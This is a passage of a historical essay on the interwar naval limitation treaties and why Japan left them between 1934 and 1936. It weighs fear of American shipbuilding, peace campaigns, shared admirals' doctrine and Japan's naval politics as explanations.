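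The new heavy cruisers, together with eight that Congress had authorized earlier, would have given the United States twenty-three. The treaty allowed it eighteen, so it gave up five that it had not begun. Japan received twelve, two thirds of the American number under the treaty but only about half of twenty-three. Japanese naval officers disliked the terms. Aberystwyth University has published two Japanese telegrams that British codebreakers intercepted. In the first, from the conference's opening weeks, the naval authorities in Tokyo demanded firmness. In the second, from near the end, the delegation in London indicated that it would accept a compromise. The pattern closely resembles that of 1921, and it doesn't depend on American codebreaking, because Yardley's bureau had closed the year before the London conference.

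The case is less clear for Britain. MacDonald, who took office four months after the act passed, wanted disarmament for its own sake and overruled the Admiralty on cruisers. A Conservative government facing the same American program might have refused. The threat also could have worked only if the British took the program seriously. Krepon notes that Stimson negotiated in London while people at home opposed paying for ships, and Congress was soon withholding all construction money.

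The American threat of 1929 was weaker than that of 1921 because it consisted mostly of ships on paper, and the United States gained less from it. Britain kept a larger total tonnage of cruisers than the United States, and Japan got close to 70 percent across the lighter classes. This supports the Maurers, because American success roughly tracked the size of the threat. But Japan already had a strong cruiser force by 1930, so it was also giving up more than it did in 1922.

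### Fear of America or the wish to save money?

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant. He thought domestic politics would have kept all three countries from spending heavily on battleships anyway. Costlow, who thinks treaties mostly ratify earlier decisions, takes a similar view. A good deal of evidence supports them. The British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921 and the Japanese by more than 8 percent. Katō had said in March 1921, months before Harding's invitation, that Japan might give up part of its building plan.

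John H. Maurer replies that people who wanted to save money had already tried and failed to limit naval building. Britain stopped work on three battlecruisers at the end of the war and waited for the Americans to follow. Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington in late 1919, was convinced they would. Earlier that year, Lloyd George had threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations unless Wilson agreed to limit the American navy. Neither approach stopped the American building program of 1916, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided it would have to start building again. If the wish to save money had been enough by itself to produce an agreement, three governments under pressure to economize should not have come so close to a naval race.

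This reply is persuasive about the need for an agreement, but it doesn't show that a threat was also needed. The American program was the main pressure on Britain and Japan to spend, so in that sense the treaty solved a problem that the American threat had created. If Congress had cancelled the program in 1920, both countries could have economized without signing anything.

Fear and the wish to save money explain different parts of the result. Realism explains the ratios well. Britain gave up a naval supremacy that Lloyd George had sworn to defend, and Japan accepted 60 percent when its navy considered 70 essential. Officials in both countries said privately that the alternative was to be outbuilt. Some of this fear was financial. Britain owed the United States a large war debt, and Lloyd George worried that a naval race might lead the Americans to demand harsh repayment terms. Japan was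 hoping for loans from Wall Street. American power would therefore have influenced both governments even if the United States had not been building ships.

Realism explains the American side of the bargain less well. A country that is sure to win a naval race has no obvious reason to stop it, and Hughes based the ratio on the existing fleets, which gave Japan more than it could have expected from an all-out race. The United States settled for less than its power might have won because Congress did not want to pay for more ships. Mearsheimer's kind of realism can't explain that choice, but Dodge's can because it takes domestic politics into account.

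Institutionalists can best explain how three governments that all wanted to stop building managed to stop at the same time. Britain's unilateral restraint failed because nothing obliged the Americans to follow, whereas Hughes's list set out what all three would give up together. The exchanges over *Mutsu* and the bases then gave Katō concessions he could present at home in return for accepting a 60 percent ratio. The threat to build more ships could make Japan want a deal, but Japan could not tell from the threat alone which deal the Americans would keep.

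The Maurers advise present-day American leaders to build up their forces as the best route to future arms control. They acknowledge that liberal politics at home helped make the 1922 treaty possible, and their own account of later events shows how much those politics mattered. By the late 1930s the United States had begun building a fleet far larger than Japan could build, a much more credible threat than the one of 1921. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper of September 1941 which predicted that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Katō had concluded from nearly the same forecast that Japan should sign a treaty, but his successors decided to attack first.

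## How much did public opinion and shared ideas matter?

Fear of American shipbuilding helps explain why Britain and Japan accepted Hughes's terms, but not why the United States called a conference while it was winning the race. Two explanations based on ideas address this gap. One is that voters and campaigners pushed their governments into talks. The other is that admirals in rival navies held much the same beliefs about war at sea, which gave governments something definite to bargain over.

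### From Borah's resolution to Harding's invitation

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, introduced a resolution in December 1920 that called for talks with Britain and Japan on cutting naval construction. He had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations, and The National Interest explains that he wanted to disprove President Wilson's claim that rejecting the League would mean more armaments. The same month, Wilson's navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was urging Congress to pay for the world's largest navy. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) reports that he called a five-year pause in building a "blunder worse than a crime". The student newspaper thought Borah had answered Japan's objection that limits were unwise while the United States remained free to build.

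The Senate's foreign relations committee approved an amended version of Borah's proposal in January 1921, according to Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). Harding, who became president in March, opposed it. On 4 May the Senate's naval committee followed his wishes and rejected it, according to a history blog, JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021). Later that month the full Senate passed it unanimously as an amendment to the navy bill. On 27 May the Republican leader in the House met Harding and confirmed that the president still opposed it, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021). Hansard (1921) records that on 30 May a British member of parliament, Joseph Kenworthy, cited the Senate's vote and asked Lloyd George to stop spending on new warships until its result was clear. Lloyd George replied that no invitation had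 arrived. Congress later adopted the resolution, and Harding invited the powers to Washington that summer.

Maurer and Maurer conclude that Borah forced Harding to act. Harding's resistance in May supports this conclusion, though he may have objected less to a conference than to Congress telling him to hold one. Somogyi and Blanton describe Harding as a politician who saw that arms limitation was popular and wanted credit for it. Public opinion matters in both accounts, and both may be right, since Harding could easily have resisted Borah in May and taken up his cause in July.

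The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks because Borah had attached his proposal to the navy bill, so a senator could vote for talks and for warships at the same time. The resolution also does not explain the whole conference, since Borah had asked only for naval talks among three governments. Harding had a separate, diplomatic reason to act that summer. Britain's alliance with Japan was due for renewal, and the leaders of the British Empire were debating their strategy in London in June and July, as Erik Goldstein describes in Goldstein and Maurer's collection.

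### Who campaigned, and for what?

In the United States, women's organizations were among the most active campaigners. The Women's Committee for World Disarmament began work in March 1921, under Emma Wold, to put public pressure on the president and Congress. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records*, it wanted an international conference and lower military spending. A cable report in Papers Past describes the mass meetings it held in fifteen states within weeks. Borah spoke at the Washington meeting on Easter Sunday. In Utah Digital Newspapers' *Harding Asked to Call Powers to Conference*, he accuses those behind the arms program of encouraging Bolshevism by spreading unrest and misery.

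Borah argued for naval disarmament on grounds of prosperity as much as peace. In the article *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, Borah (1921) warned that Germany might yet dominate Europe economically because the victors had taken away its army and navy, leaving its people free to put all their energy into farming and industry.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wanted much more than the naval treaty, which left armies unchanged. Its American section sought complete disarmament and at first thought that campaigning against chemical weapons alone was futile. On 11 December 1921, when the Washington talks were stuck on the ratio, the social reformer Jane Addams led 500 women with torches past the White House. The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921) reports that their meeting had passed a resolution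 against chemical warfare.

Protestant churches campaigned too, mainly through the Federal Council of Churches. Frederick Libby, a Quaker and former minister, ran the National Council for Limitation of Armaments, which coordinated church, women's, farm and labor groups. Libby's council dates from the autumn of 1921, after Harding had issued his invitations, so it can't have brought the conference about, though it could make failure more embarrassing for the delegates.

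In Britain, Lord Northcliffe and his brother Lord Rothermere used their newspapers to attack warship building as a waste of money. They wanted to cut government spending during a slump, but like supporters of disarmament, they called for less warship building. The Union of Democratic Control had argued since 1914 that secret diplomacy and reliance on armed strength had caused the war. The League of Nations Union wanted countries to depend on collective security, meaning joint action against any aggressor, so that each could safely have fewer arms.

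Brian McKercher, in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, argues that domestic politics almost alone shaped British policy on naval limits in the 1920s. That is a large claim, but he defines domestic politics broadly, counting the Treasury's reluctance to spend and the government's fear of losing elections along with the campaigners. Ministers who wanted money for social programs could find it by building fewer ships, even without pressure from campaigners. It is also hard to separate public pressure from agreement, because a government that already agrees with its voters doesn't need them to push it. Beiriger's *Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement*, a review of recent books on British strategy, notes David French's view that Lloyd George, Balfour, Churchill and their colleagues were in step with public opinion.

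Japan's best-known campaigner for disarmament was Ozaki Yukio, a former minister who had sat in the Diet, the Japanese parliament, since it first met in 1890. Early in February 1921 his party expelled him, officially for failing to support its bill on voting rights. Waikato Times' *Japanese Politics* (1921) reports a belief that he was really expelled for calling for a disarmament agreement. A few days later the Diet voted on a motion to agree naval limits with Britain and the United States. It lost by 245 votes to 33 according to one cable in Papers Past and by 225 to 38 according to another, so at most about one in seven of those voting supported it. The leader of the main opposition party defended the plan for sixteen capital ships as vital.

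Businessmen were more receptive. According to another report in Papers Past, a committee of the Osaka Chamber of Commerce resolved in June to petition the government to start talks with Britain and the United States. But the Diet that had heavily defeated Ozaki's motion in February was still sitting when Japan accepted the American ratio in December. The main change since February was that the United States had made an offer.

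### Can a movement matter without winning votes?

In *Beyond Appeasement*, Lynch (2007) argues that interwar peace movements shaped what governments could treat as legitimate. On this account, a campaign can matter without converting any minister, because ministers have to defend their choices by the standards it has spread. The number of votes for disarmament may therefore be a poor measure of what the campaigns achieved.

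The Japanese record offers some support. The Diet members who spoke against the motion of February 1921 said that they approved of disarmament in principle and objected only to Japan's taking the lead. That made it awkward for Japan to refuse once another country had taken the lead. In July 1927 Vice-Admiral Kobayashi Seizō, Japan's chief naval adviser at the Geneva conference, privately gave Tokyo four reasons to accept a compromise. One was that Japan's international position would suffer if other countries held it responsible for a breakdown. His other reasons were more conventional, such as the danger of a naval race, and his superiors rejected his advice. So the wish to avoid blame was real, but in this case it wasn't strong enough to change Japan's policy.

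Lynch also defends the movements against the charge that they were naive and led to appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler in the hope of avoiding war. The charge resembles Dodge's argument about the lulling effect, but it blames campaigners instead of treaties. The League of Nations Union's program supports Lynch's defense, since it called for joint action against aggressors, which is nearly the opposite of making concessions to them.

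But campaigners for both a stronger League and a smaller navy wanted the navy to do more with fewer ships. McKercher points out that Britain, as the League's leading naval member, might have had to enforce economic sanctions at sea, for which it needed cruisers. The campaigners could therefore have weakened resistance to aggression without favoring appeasement.

### What did the admirals have in common?

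Few admirals had much sympathy for disarmament campaigners, but admirals shared a professional doctrine. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan taught that command of the sea went to the navy that concentrated its battleships and won a decisive battle. In 1918 Tōgō Heihachirō, the Japanese admiral who had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, expressed his "deep and cordial reverence" for Mahan's judgment.

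Some historians think the treaties were possible because every navy agreed that battleships decided wars. Governments could bargain in battleships because a ratio meant roughly the same thing in London, Washington and Tokyo. On this view, political scientists have drawn the wrong lessons from the treaties. Optimists cite them as proof that arms control can regulate a rivalry, and pessimists as proof that dictatorships can't be trusted to keep their word. Both assume that rival navies will agree on what to measure.

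The historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, shows how the same beliefs could also produce conflict. Japanese planners had learned that the American navy thought it needed at least a three-to-two superiority to fight its way across the Pacific. A Japanese navy with 60 percent of American strength would give the Americans more than that, at 1.67 to 1, while one with 70 percent would hold them below it, at 1.43 to 1. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation at Washington and a fierce opponent of the navy minister who shared his surname, said that planners who start from the same premises and reliable data should reach identical conclusions, and that this was why the Americans tried to impose 60 percent and Japan demanded 70.

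American officers reasoned the same way. At Geneva in 1927, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that even 50 percent would practically give them parity in their home waters, so 60 was generous. Officers who thought alike could also alarm one another. When 56 American warships cruised to Australia and New Zealand in 1925, Katō Kanji and his subordinates, who had been planning to meet an attack across the Pacific, took the cruise for a full rehearsal of one.

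The shared doctrine therefore helped negotiators decide what to count but made it harder to agree on how many ships each side should have, and politicians had to settle that. Ernest May notes in his foreword to the collection that naval officers criticized the Washington treaties from the start because they thought the size of a fleet should depend on possible threats, not budgets. Any part the admirals played in making the treaties possible was therefore unintended.

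### How did the common understanding break down?

A battleship ratio is a good measure of naval strength only if battleships do most of the fighting. In 1923 Japanese planners added an earlier stage to their war plan, in which large, fast submarines would wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. Rear Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa worked out the tactics over the next two years as commander of a submarine squadron.

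Submarines did not fit a ratio because they were not meant to fight other submarines. Japanese planners needed enough of them to damage a battle fleet, however many submarines the Americans had. Before the London conference of 1930, they put the requirement at 78,000 tons. The treaty allowed Japan 52,700 tons, which equaled the American total but was about a third less than the requirement.

Heavy cruisers caused a similar problem. A Japanese staff study of 1929 concluded that American cruisers had enough range to link Hawaii, Guam, the Philippines, Samoa and the Aleutians, and expressed fear that the Pacific was turning into an American lake. The extra range reduced the protection that distance had given Japan under the 1922 bargain.

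The navies also came to disagree about what a ratio was for. As long as officers treated the number as a military requirement, they could argue over 60 or 70 percent using maps and estimates of range. Katō Kanji added a second argument, that a sovereign country had a right to equal armament, so even 70 percent was a concession. Calculations about a battle in the western Pacific could not settle that claim. Japan took a similar position in the 1930s, when it asked for a common upper limit while the other delegates still wanted to discuss what each navy needed.

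### Why did the same ideas fail at Geneva?

The Geneva conference of 1927 is a hard case for both explanations. British campaigners were well organized, and one of their leaders, Viscount Cecil of the League of Nations Union, sat in the cabinet. He resigned that August in protest at the conference's failure. The admirals' common understanding was also largely intact, and naval officers had more influence at Geneva than at Washington, so Geneva should have been the easier conference if shared professional beliefs were enough to produce agreement.

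The officers did come close to one agreement. In mid-July Kobayashi and a British delegate, Vice-Admiral Frederick Field, worked out a formula that would have given Japan 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers. Kobayashi calculated that equality in submarines would raise Japan's total for all the lighter classes to 68.7 percent, only 1.3 points short of his instructions. The navy ministry in Tokyo ordered the delegates to withdraw the formula, and American naval advisers opposed it. The two admirals could reach a compromise through professional understanding, but they couldn't make their superiors accept it.

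Popular pressure could make a government want an agreement, but voters who wanted fewer warships had no particular reason to prefer small cruisers to large ones, the issue dividing Britain and the United States at Geneva. Nobody there offered the public anything as simple as Hughes's list of ships to scrap.

Public opinion may also take time to affect policy. The Labour Party had adopted the campaigners' views on foreign and naval policy almost completely, and it took office in June 1929, less than a year before the London treaty. One could therefore see the treaty as a delayed result of the anger over Geneva. McKercher doubts this because he thinks the Conservative cabinet had settled the argument over cruisers before it lost power and Labour followed the Conservatives' plan. But MacDonald had to overrule the Admiralty on cruisers, which a Conservative prime minister might not have done.

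The view that popular pressure was decisive is even harder to defend for the 1930s. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial poll run by the League of Nations Union, more than ten million people in Britain favored reducing armaments by international agreement. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty while the poll was under way. British voters could influence their own government, but the treaty's future depended on the Japanese government.

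### Did only free countries feel the pressure?

Some realists would say this was bound to happen, because campaigners can pressure only a government that lets them organize. On this view, a peace movement weakens the democracies' bargaining position but not their rivals'. Maurer and Maurer partly agree. They think a liberal outlook common to all three countries created the pressure for talks in 1921, and that governments without a free press face no comparable pressure.

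Japan in the 1920s doesn't fit the simple version of the charge. Ozaki lost badly in the Diet but kept campaigning. On New Year's Day 1922 he sent cards to the leading men of a village in Mie Prefecture, which he represented, making his case for cutting armaments and asking them to decide for or against it. Yamawaki and Ozaki's *New Year's card sent from Ozaki Yukio January, 1921* (1922) is the governor's confidential report on the cards to several ministers. The governor had made discreet inquiries and found that the recipients agreed with Ozaki. They were Ozaki's constituents, so they hardly represent the country, but the report shows that a Japanese politician could ask the public for its opinion on arms control and that the authorities kept watch when he did.

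Opponents of the ratio believed that public opinion mattered. Katō Kanji complained for years that a lack of support at home had handicapped him at Washington, even though the government had prompted newspapers to demand 70 percent. He was determined not to let it happen again. In February 1930, as chief of the Naval General Staff, he wrote to a fellow admiral in London asking for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression". He expected them to stir up the public and force the government to take a harder line.

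His campaign shows a weakness in the idea that free discussion favors arms control, since the public could hear Katō Kanji as well as Ozaki. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, finds that well-connected journalists argued both for and against the treaties during the 1920s. The navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and from mid-1933 its ministry tried to regain it by issuing many booklets and pamphlets.

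The realist charge is much stronger for the 1930s. Japan's party cabinets ended in 1932, and Fouraker, in *Saitō Takao and Parliamentary Politics in 1930s Japan*, notes that no party member became prime minister between then and 1945. According to *Time*, when Ozaki returned from abroad at 74, he expected to be assassinated, and squads of police were waiting on the dock at Kobe. In 1922 the American and British governments could see that some Japanese wanted smaller fleets and were able to say so, but they could not know whether that would still be true when the treaty came up for renewal.

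## Why did Japan leave the treaties between 1934 and 1936?

The Japanese officers who opposed the ratio lost the argument over the London treaty in 1930, but within four years they controlled the navy. The historian Roger Dingman describes the quarrel in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In London, an American senator, David Reed, and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, had worked out a compromise that left Japan with little more than 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted that Japan's honor and safety required a clear 70 percent in cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, answered that a breakdown in the talks would start an arms race Japan could not win. He finally went to the emperor, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. Katō gave way, and a fistfight broke out in the Japanese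 delegation in London.

The quarrel then turned to whether a cabinet could bind the navy. Under the constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and Katō's supporters argued that ministers had no right to fix the navy's strength against the advice of its staff. Hamaguchi needed the help of the last surviving elder statesman, a very senior admiral and the emperor himself to get the treaty through the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties. Six weeks after it passed, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Katō began driving supporters of the treaties out of influential posts, and Ōsumi Mineo, as navy minister, retired several of them in 1933 and 1934.

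In January 1934 the American ambassador in Tokyo thought the Japanese navy was trying to put itself in the strongest possible position before the conference due the following year, according to a summary of his report in a U.S. State Department list of documents. In March MacDonald told the American negotiator Norman Davis that Britain and the United States should both refuse any increase in Japan's ratio, and should tell Japan so separately.

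People who followed the Japanese navy could predict the probable outcome of the preliminary talks before they began in London in October 1934. On 7 September the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Fred Rogers, wrote that Japan would demand equality and denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. The Spectator's *The Voice of the Generals* (1934) reports that Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku said much the same in Seattle, on his way to represent the navy in London. The Americans and Japanese first met on 24 October, and Japan asked for a common upper limit. The talks adjourned on 19 December. When news of the decision to end the treaty reached Tokyo, senior officers joyfully sent it by wireless to every squadron and naval base, according to Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934). Japan gave formal notice on 29 December.

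The reaction abroad was mild. The Times of London, in a comment reprinted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, called the event grave but "universally foreseen". Davis (1934), in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, advised Hull not to pillory Japan for something it had a legal right to do. He added that Japan had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty, but that he was not then dealing with that violation.

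When the second London conference opened in December 1935, Admiral Nagano, the chief Japanese delegate, had very little room to negotiate. Papers Past's *Admiral Nagano's Difficulty* gives his latest instructions from Tokyo as "no rupture but no concession". The other delegations would reconsider the common upper limit only on condition that Japan would drop it for good if they still objected. They did object, and the Japanese left on 15 January 1936. Their spokesman blamed the others' "adamant opposition", according to Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*, and Japan said it had no intention of starting a naval race. Dingman found American newspapers quite calm about the withdrawal, and the Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!"

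### Why did Britain and the United States refuse equal fleets?

The United States objected that equal fleets would not make countries equally safe. Hull said that every nation wanted equal security, but that their defensive needs differed and so they could not all have the same armaments. Britain and the United States had coasts and possessions on several oceans, whereas nearly everything the Japanese navy had to defend lay in the western Pacific.

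A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose, as in the earlier Guam example, that a fleet loses a tenth of its fighting power for every thousand nautical miles it sails, but that Japan and the United States now each have a fleet of strength 10.

- An American fleet from Hawaii would reach Japan with 6.6 and meet 10. A Japanese fleet attacking Hawaii would face the same odds.
- Manila is about 1,700 miles from Tokyo and 4,700 from Hawaii. In a battle there, Japan would have 8.3 and the United States 5.3.
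- At 60 percent of American strength, Japan would have about 5 at Manila, slightly less than the United States.

With equal fleets, then, each country would have been safe at home, but the Philippines would have been defenceless against Japan. A Japanese statement in Papers Past's *Full Security* promised that sweeping reductions on Japan's terms would remove "any possible menace" to the powers. That claim was reasonable for California and Honshu but weak for Manila, Hong Kong or Shanghai.

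Britain's position was worse. From June 1935 Germany could build up to 35 percent of British tonnage. If Britain had a fleet of 10 and kept 4 at home to watch Germany, it could send 6 to Singapore, against a Japanese fleet of 10. *Japan's Withdrawal* (Papers Past) reports complaints from people close to the conference that Japan had paid too much attention to its own needs and too little to those of others. Japan could have made the same complaint about the ratio, which protected the Western colonies by leaving Japan somewhat insecure in its own waters. No fleet ratio could have made both the colonies and Japan entirely safe.

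The remaining powers could not agree on fleet totals, so their treaty of March 1936 limited the size of ships and required advance notice of construction. They still hoped Japan would accept some of its terms, but Japan refused. The State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* includes documents on Japan's later refusals to limit the size of battleship guns and to exchange building information. Without Japan's agreement, the limit on guns went from 14 inches back to 16 inches.

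### Five explanations and how to test them

Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), a history of the second London conference, is the main source for the view that Japan left the treaties because of a calculation about the balance of power in the Pacific. Sadao Asada emphasizes a struggle inside the Japanese navy. Steven Ward, a political scientist, thinks that resentment of Japan's unequal rank drove its policy. Other accounts begin with Japan's ambitions in China. Maurer and Maurer stress the belief that Americans would not build warships. Historians should be able to test each explanation against the documents.

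| Explanation | Mechanism | What the documents should show |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation (Pelz) | The balance was turning against Japan under the treaties, and its admirals expected to do better outside them | Forecasts of a falling ratio, with the exit timed to match |
| Capture of the navy (Asada) | Opponents of the treaties replaced the officers who supported them | Officers who disagreed about the same facts, and a new policy soon after the new appointments |
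| Unequal rank (Ward) | The ratio marked Japan as inferior and discredited politicians who defended it | Demands for equality even where a higher ratio would have met military needs |
| Expansion in China | Japan needed a fleet that could stop Britain and the United States from interfering | Pressure to leave from the army and others who wanted control of the mainland |
| American unwillingness to build (Maurer and Maurer) | Japanese leaders no longer feared losing a race | Forecasts that Congress would not pay for a larger fleet |

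### Was the balance turning against Japan?

The timetable in the London treaty gave Japanese planners a good reason to worry. The United States had agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, and Dingman gives the result as a Japanese ratio of 72.2 percent in 1935, declining to just above 60 percent in 1938. If one assumes that each American cruiser displaced 10,000 tons and that one of the last three joined the fleet each year, the decline looks like this:

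| End of year | American heavy cruisers | Japan's tonnage as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 72 percent |
| 1936 | 16 | 68 percent |
| 1937 | 17 | 64 percent |
| 1938 | 18 | 60 percent |

In 1936, the last year of the treaties, Japan would therefore have fallen below the 70 percent its navy considered essential. Dingman reports that new American submarines and aircraft carriers also had twice the cruising range of their predecessors, which reduced the protection Japan got from distance. In 1934 Congress approved building more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years.

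This evidence shows why Japanese officers disliked the treaties, but not why leaving would help. The United States was still building up to the treaty limit. If Japan ended the limit, American shipyards could exceed it, and the freeze on Pacific bases would also end. A planner who feared the American navy of 1938 had more reason to fear one with no limit. Leaving made sense only if Japan expected an advantage outside the treaties that the Americans would be slow to match. One possibility was the giant battleships that Japan began designing in 1934.

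In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) offers a more careful version of the strategic argument. He thinks withdrawal was rational for the navy as an institution, because its duty was to oppose any agreement that endangered the country, and by the mid-1930s the Washington system did. But a government also has to consider diplomacy, and he thinks Japan's leaders should have overruled their admirals. A summary of his views in Meiji University's *Japan's Rush to the Pacific War* (2017) describes the American threat as limited and Japan's decision as an overreaction. In his later book, Fatton argues that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

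If Fatton is right, ship numbers can't explain why Japan left the treaties. Hamaguchi had seen the same cruiser timetable in the 1930 deal and concluded that Japan should sign.

### The fight inside the navy

Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy during the 1920s. The opposition was strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned wars, while the ministry had to keep within a budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the minister who had signed the 1922 treaty, kept the opposition in check. He became prime minister and built up a group of officers who supported the treaties, but he died in August 1923 and left no successor with the same authority. Katō Kanji, who had declared in Washington that war with America "starts today", organized the opposition.

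The order of events fits Asada's account well. In 1930 officers who supported the treaties still held important posts, and a divided navy lost to a determined prime minister. By 1934 most of those officers had gone, and the navy was united enough to insist on leaving. Dingman notes that diplomats and even generals warned that the navy's policy was folly because it would provoke foreign hostility and an arms race. The rejoicing that followed the decision in December 1934 suggests that the navy regarded it as a victory at home as well as a strategic necessity.

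This explanation leaves out why everybody else gave in. In a report from early 1935 held by Papers Past, the Tokyo correspondent of The Times wrote that the armed services were part of the government rather than its instruments, and that the public trusted them but not politicians. He found that even moderates accepted the end of the Washington treaty, because they hoped that getting rid of the ratio would calm the navy.

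Fatton traces the navy's influence to defects in civil-military relations that dated from the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. Those defects can't by themselves explain Japan's departure from the treaties, because they already existed in 1922 and 1930, when governments signed treaties that many officers hated. By 1934, Japan no longer had party cabinets willing to use their authority against the navy, or many senior admirals willing to help them. The seizure of Manchuria and the Depression had damaged the politicians who believed in cooperation with the West, and the murder of Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had fought the navy and won, had shown how dangerous it was to oppose it.

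### Did unequal rank matter more than security?

Ward argues in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) that rising states become dangerous when they conclude that the established powers will never accept them as equals. He calls this "status immobility". A government that only wants a larger share of ships or territory can often bargain. But once people believe that the rules themselves keep their country down, nationalists can more easily argue for breaking the rules, and moderates struggle to defend them. Nationalists may then take power, or moderates may adopt their policies to survive. The moderates in The Times's report, who hoped that ending the ratio would calm the navy, behaved roughly as Ward would expect.

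Japan had clear evidence of unequal treatment. In 1919 it asked for a statement of racial equality in the founding document of the League of Nations, and Woodrow Wilson blocked it by requiring a unanimous vote. In 1924 Congress barred Japanese immigrants, ending an informal arrangement under which Japan had limited emigration itself. *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) reports that in November 1934 Davis told Matsudaira that the Japanese people disliked the ratio because of a misunderstanding. Matsudaira replied that the real cause was the immigration law, which had branded them as an inferior race, and that they saw the same judgment in the naval ratio. Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen".

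Matsudaira was an odd person to make the argument about rank, because he had negotiated the 1930 compromise. He may have been repeating instructions, or he may have seen opinion change at home. In either case, his remark shows that Japanese officials thought the argument was worth making to foreigners, but it does not prove that concern about rank determined the policy.

The demand for equality is better evidence that Japan wanted status as well as safety. Japanese planners had argued for years that 70 percent would be enough to win a battle in the western Pacific. A navy concerned only with winning that battle would have asked for 70 percent, or perhaps 80 as a bargaining position, but Japan asked for 100. Dingman thinks that by 1936 years of haggling over fleets had made them a measure of status as well as safety. But the demand could also have been a way to leave the treaties, since the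 other powers were sure to refuse it and the Japanese public was sure to support it.

Critics have found Ward's evidence thin in other respects. In *Steven Ward. Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), Kanti Bajpai counts fewer than twenty primary sources for all five of Ward's historical and present-day cases. He adds that territory, trade and military strength could explain much of the same behavior, and that Ward concedes he can't say how much status contributed. Another reviewer, Anne Clunan, finds the book more persuasive. She thinks Ward shows that the leaders he studied did not face security threats serious enough to justify the risks they took.

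Oh questions why, if resentment drove Japan out of the treaties, it took fifteen years to do so. Japan suffered its two great humiliations in 1919 and 1924, yet it accepted the ratio in 1922 and again, with modest improvements, in 1930. He answers that a country can seek status in more than one way. Until 1930 most of the Japanese elite believed that restraint would win Japan recognition as a civilized great power, equal to the Western countries and ahead of the rest of Asia. Keeping a naval treaty was part of that restraint, and it also helped Japan get foreign loans. The Depression then discredited this approach, and people who had always favored asserting Japan's power found a much larger audience.

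This is a reasonable repair, though it makes the theory harder to refute. If concern for status can lead a country both to sign a treaty and to denounce it, the explanation depends mostly on what changed the elite's mind, which in Oh's account was an economic collapse. *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, a chapter in the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee's book *Ascending Order*, also begins with status. Oh describes Mukherjee as more interested in whether an institution treats a rising power fairly and lets it into the inner circle. Japan was in the inner circle in 1922, as one of three powers that mattered, which may be one reason it tolerated the ratio for a time.

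### Did the treaties stand in the way of expansion in China?

The simplest account is that Japan wanted to dominate China and the treaties were in its way. By 1934 there was plenty of evidence of this ambition. In April an official Japanese statement said that Japan had to keep peace and order in East Asia and must act alone if necessary. In July newspapers reported that Japan was insisting on keeping political questions out of the coming naval conference. Timaru Herald's *"Hands Off China" Policy* (1934) reports a claim from Tokyo that Britain and the United States had agreed, though officials in Washington doubted it. The Spectator describes a pamphlet that the Japanese War Office issued that autumn, apparently without consulting the rest of the government. The pamphlet cited the defense of Manchukuo as a reason to triple the air force.

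The Nine-Power Treaty was an obstacle to Japanese expansion in China, but it was a separate agreement, and Japan could break it without ending the naval treaty. Japan had seized Manchuria while the naval ratio was in force. The ratio could have mattered more for further expansion, because a larger conquest in China carried a greater risk that Britain or the United States would send a fleet. According to The National Interest, Japanese planners had used this argument after the First World War, when they wanted sixteen capital ships partly so that Japan could follow a bolder policy on the mainland without American interference.

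Expansion in China doesn't explain why Japan left the naval treaty when it did. If it were the main reason, the army should have led the campaign to leave, since China was mostly the army's business, but Dingman reports that generals warned against the navy's policy. A general who expected to fight in China or against the Soviet Union had good reason not to want an arms race with the United States, which would use up steel and money. Expansion does explain why Japan was on worse terms with the other powers, and why it refused to discuss a political settlement of the kind that had supported the 1922 treaty.

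### Did Japan think that Americans would not build?

Maurer and Maurer argue that the Depression turned Americans inward and that Japanese naval leaders noticed. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not keep up with American shipyards. According to the Maurers, his successors decided that American industry would matter little if American politicians were unwilling to use it. They add that Roosevelt at first confirmed this impression. Even after Japan left the conference in 1936, he tried to bring it back by limiting American naval construction.

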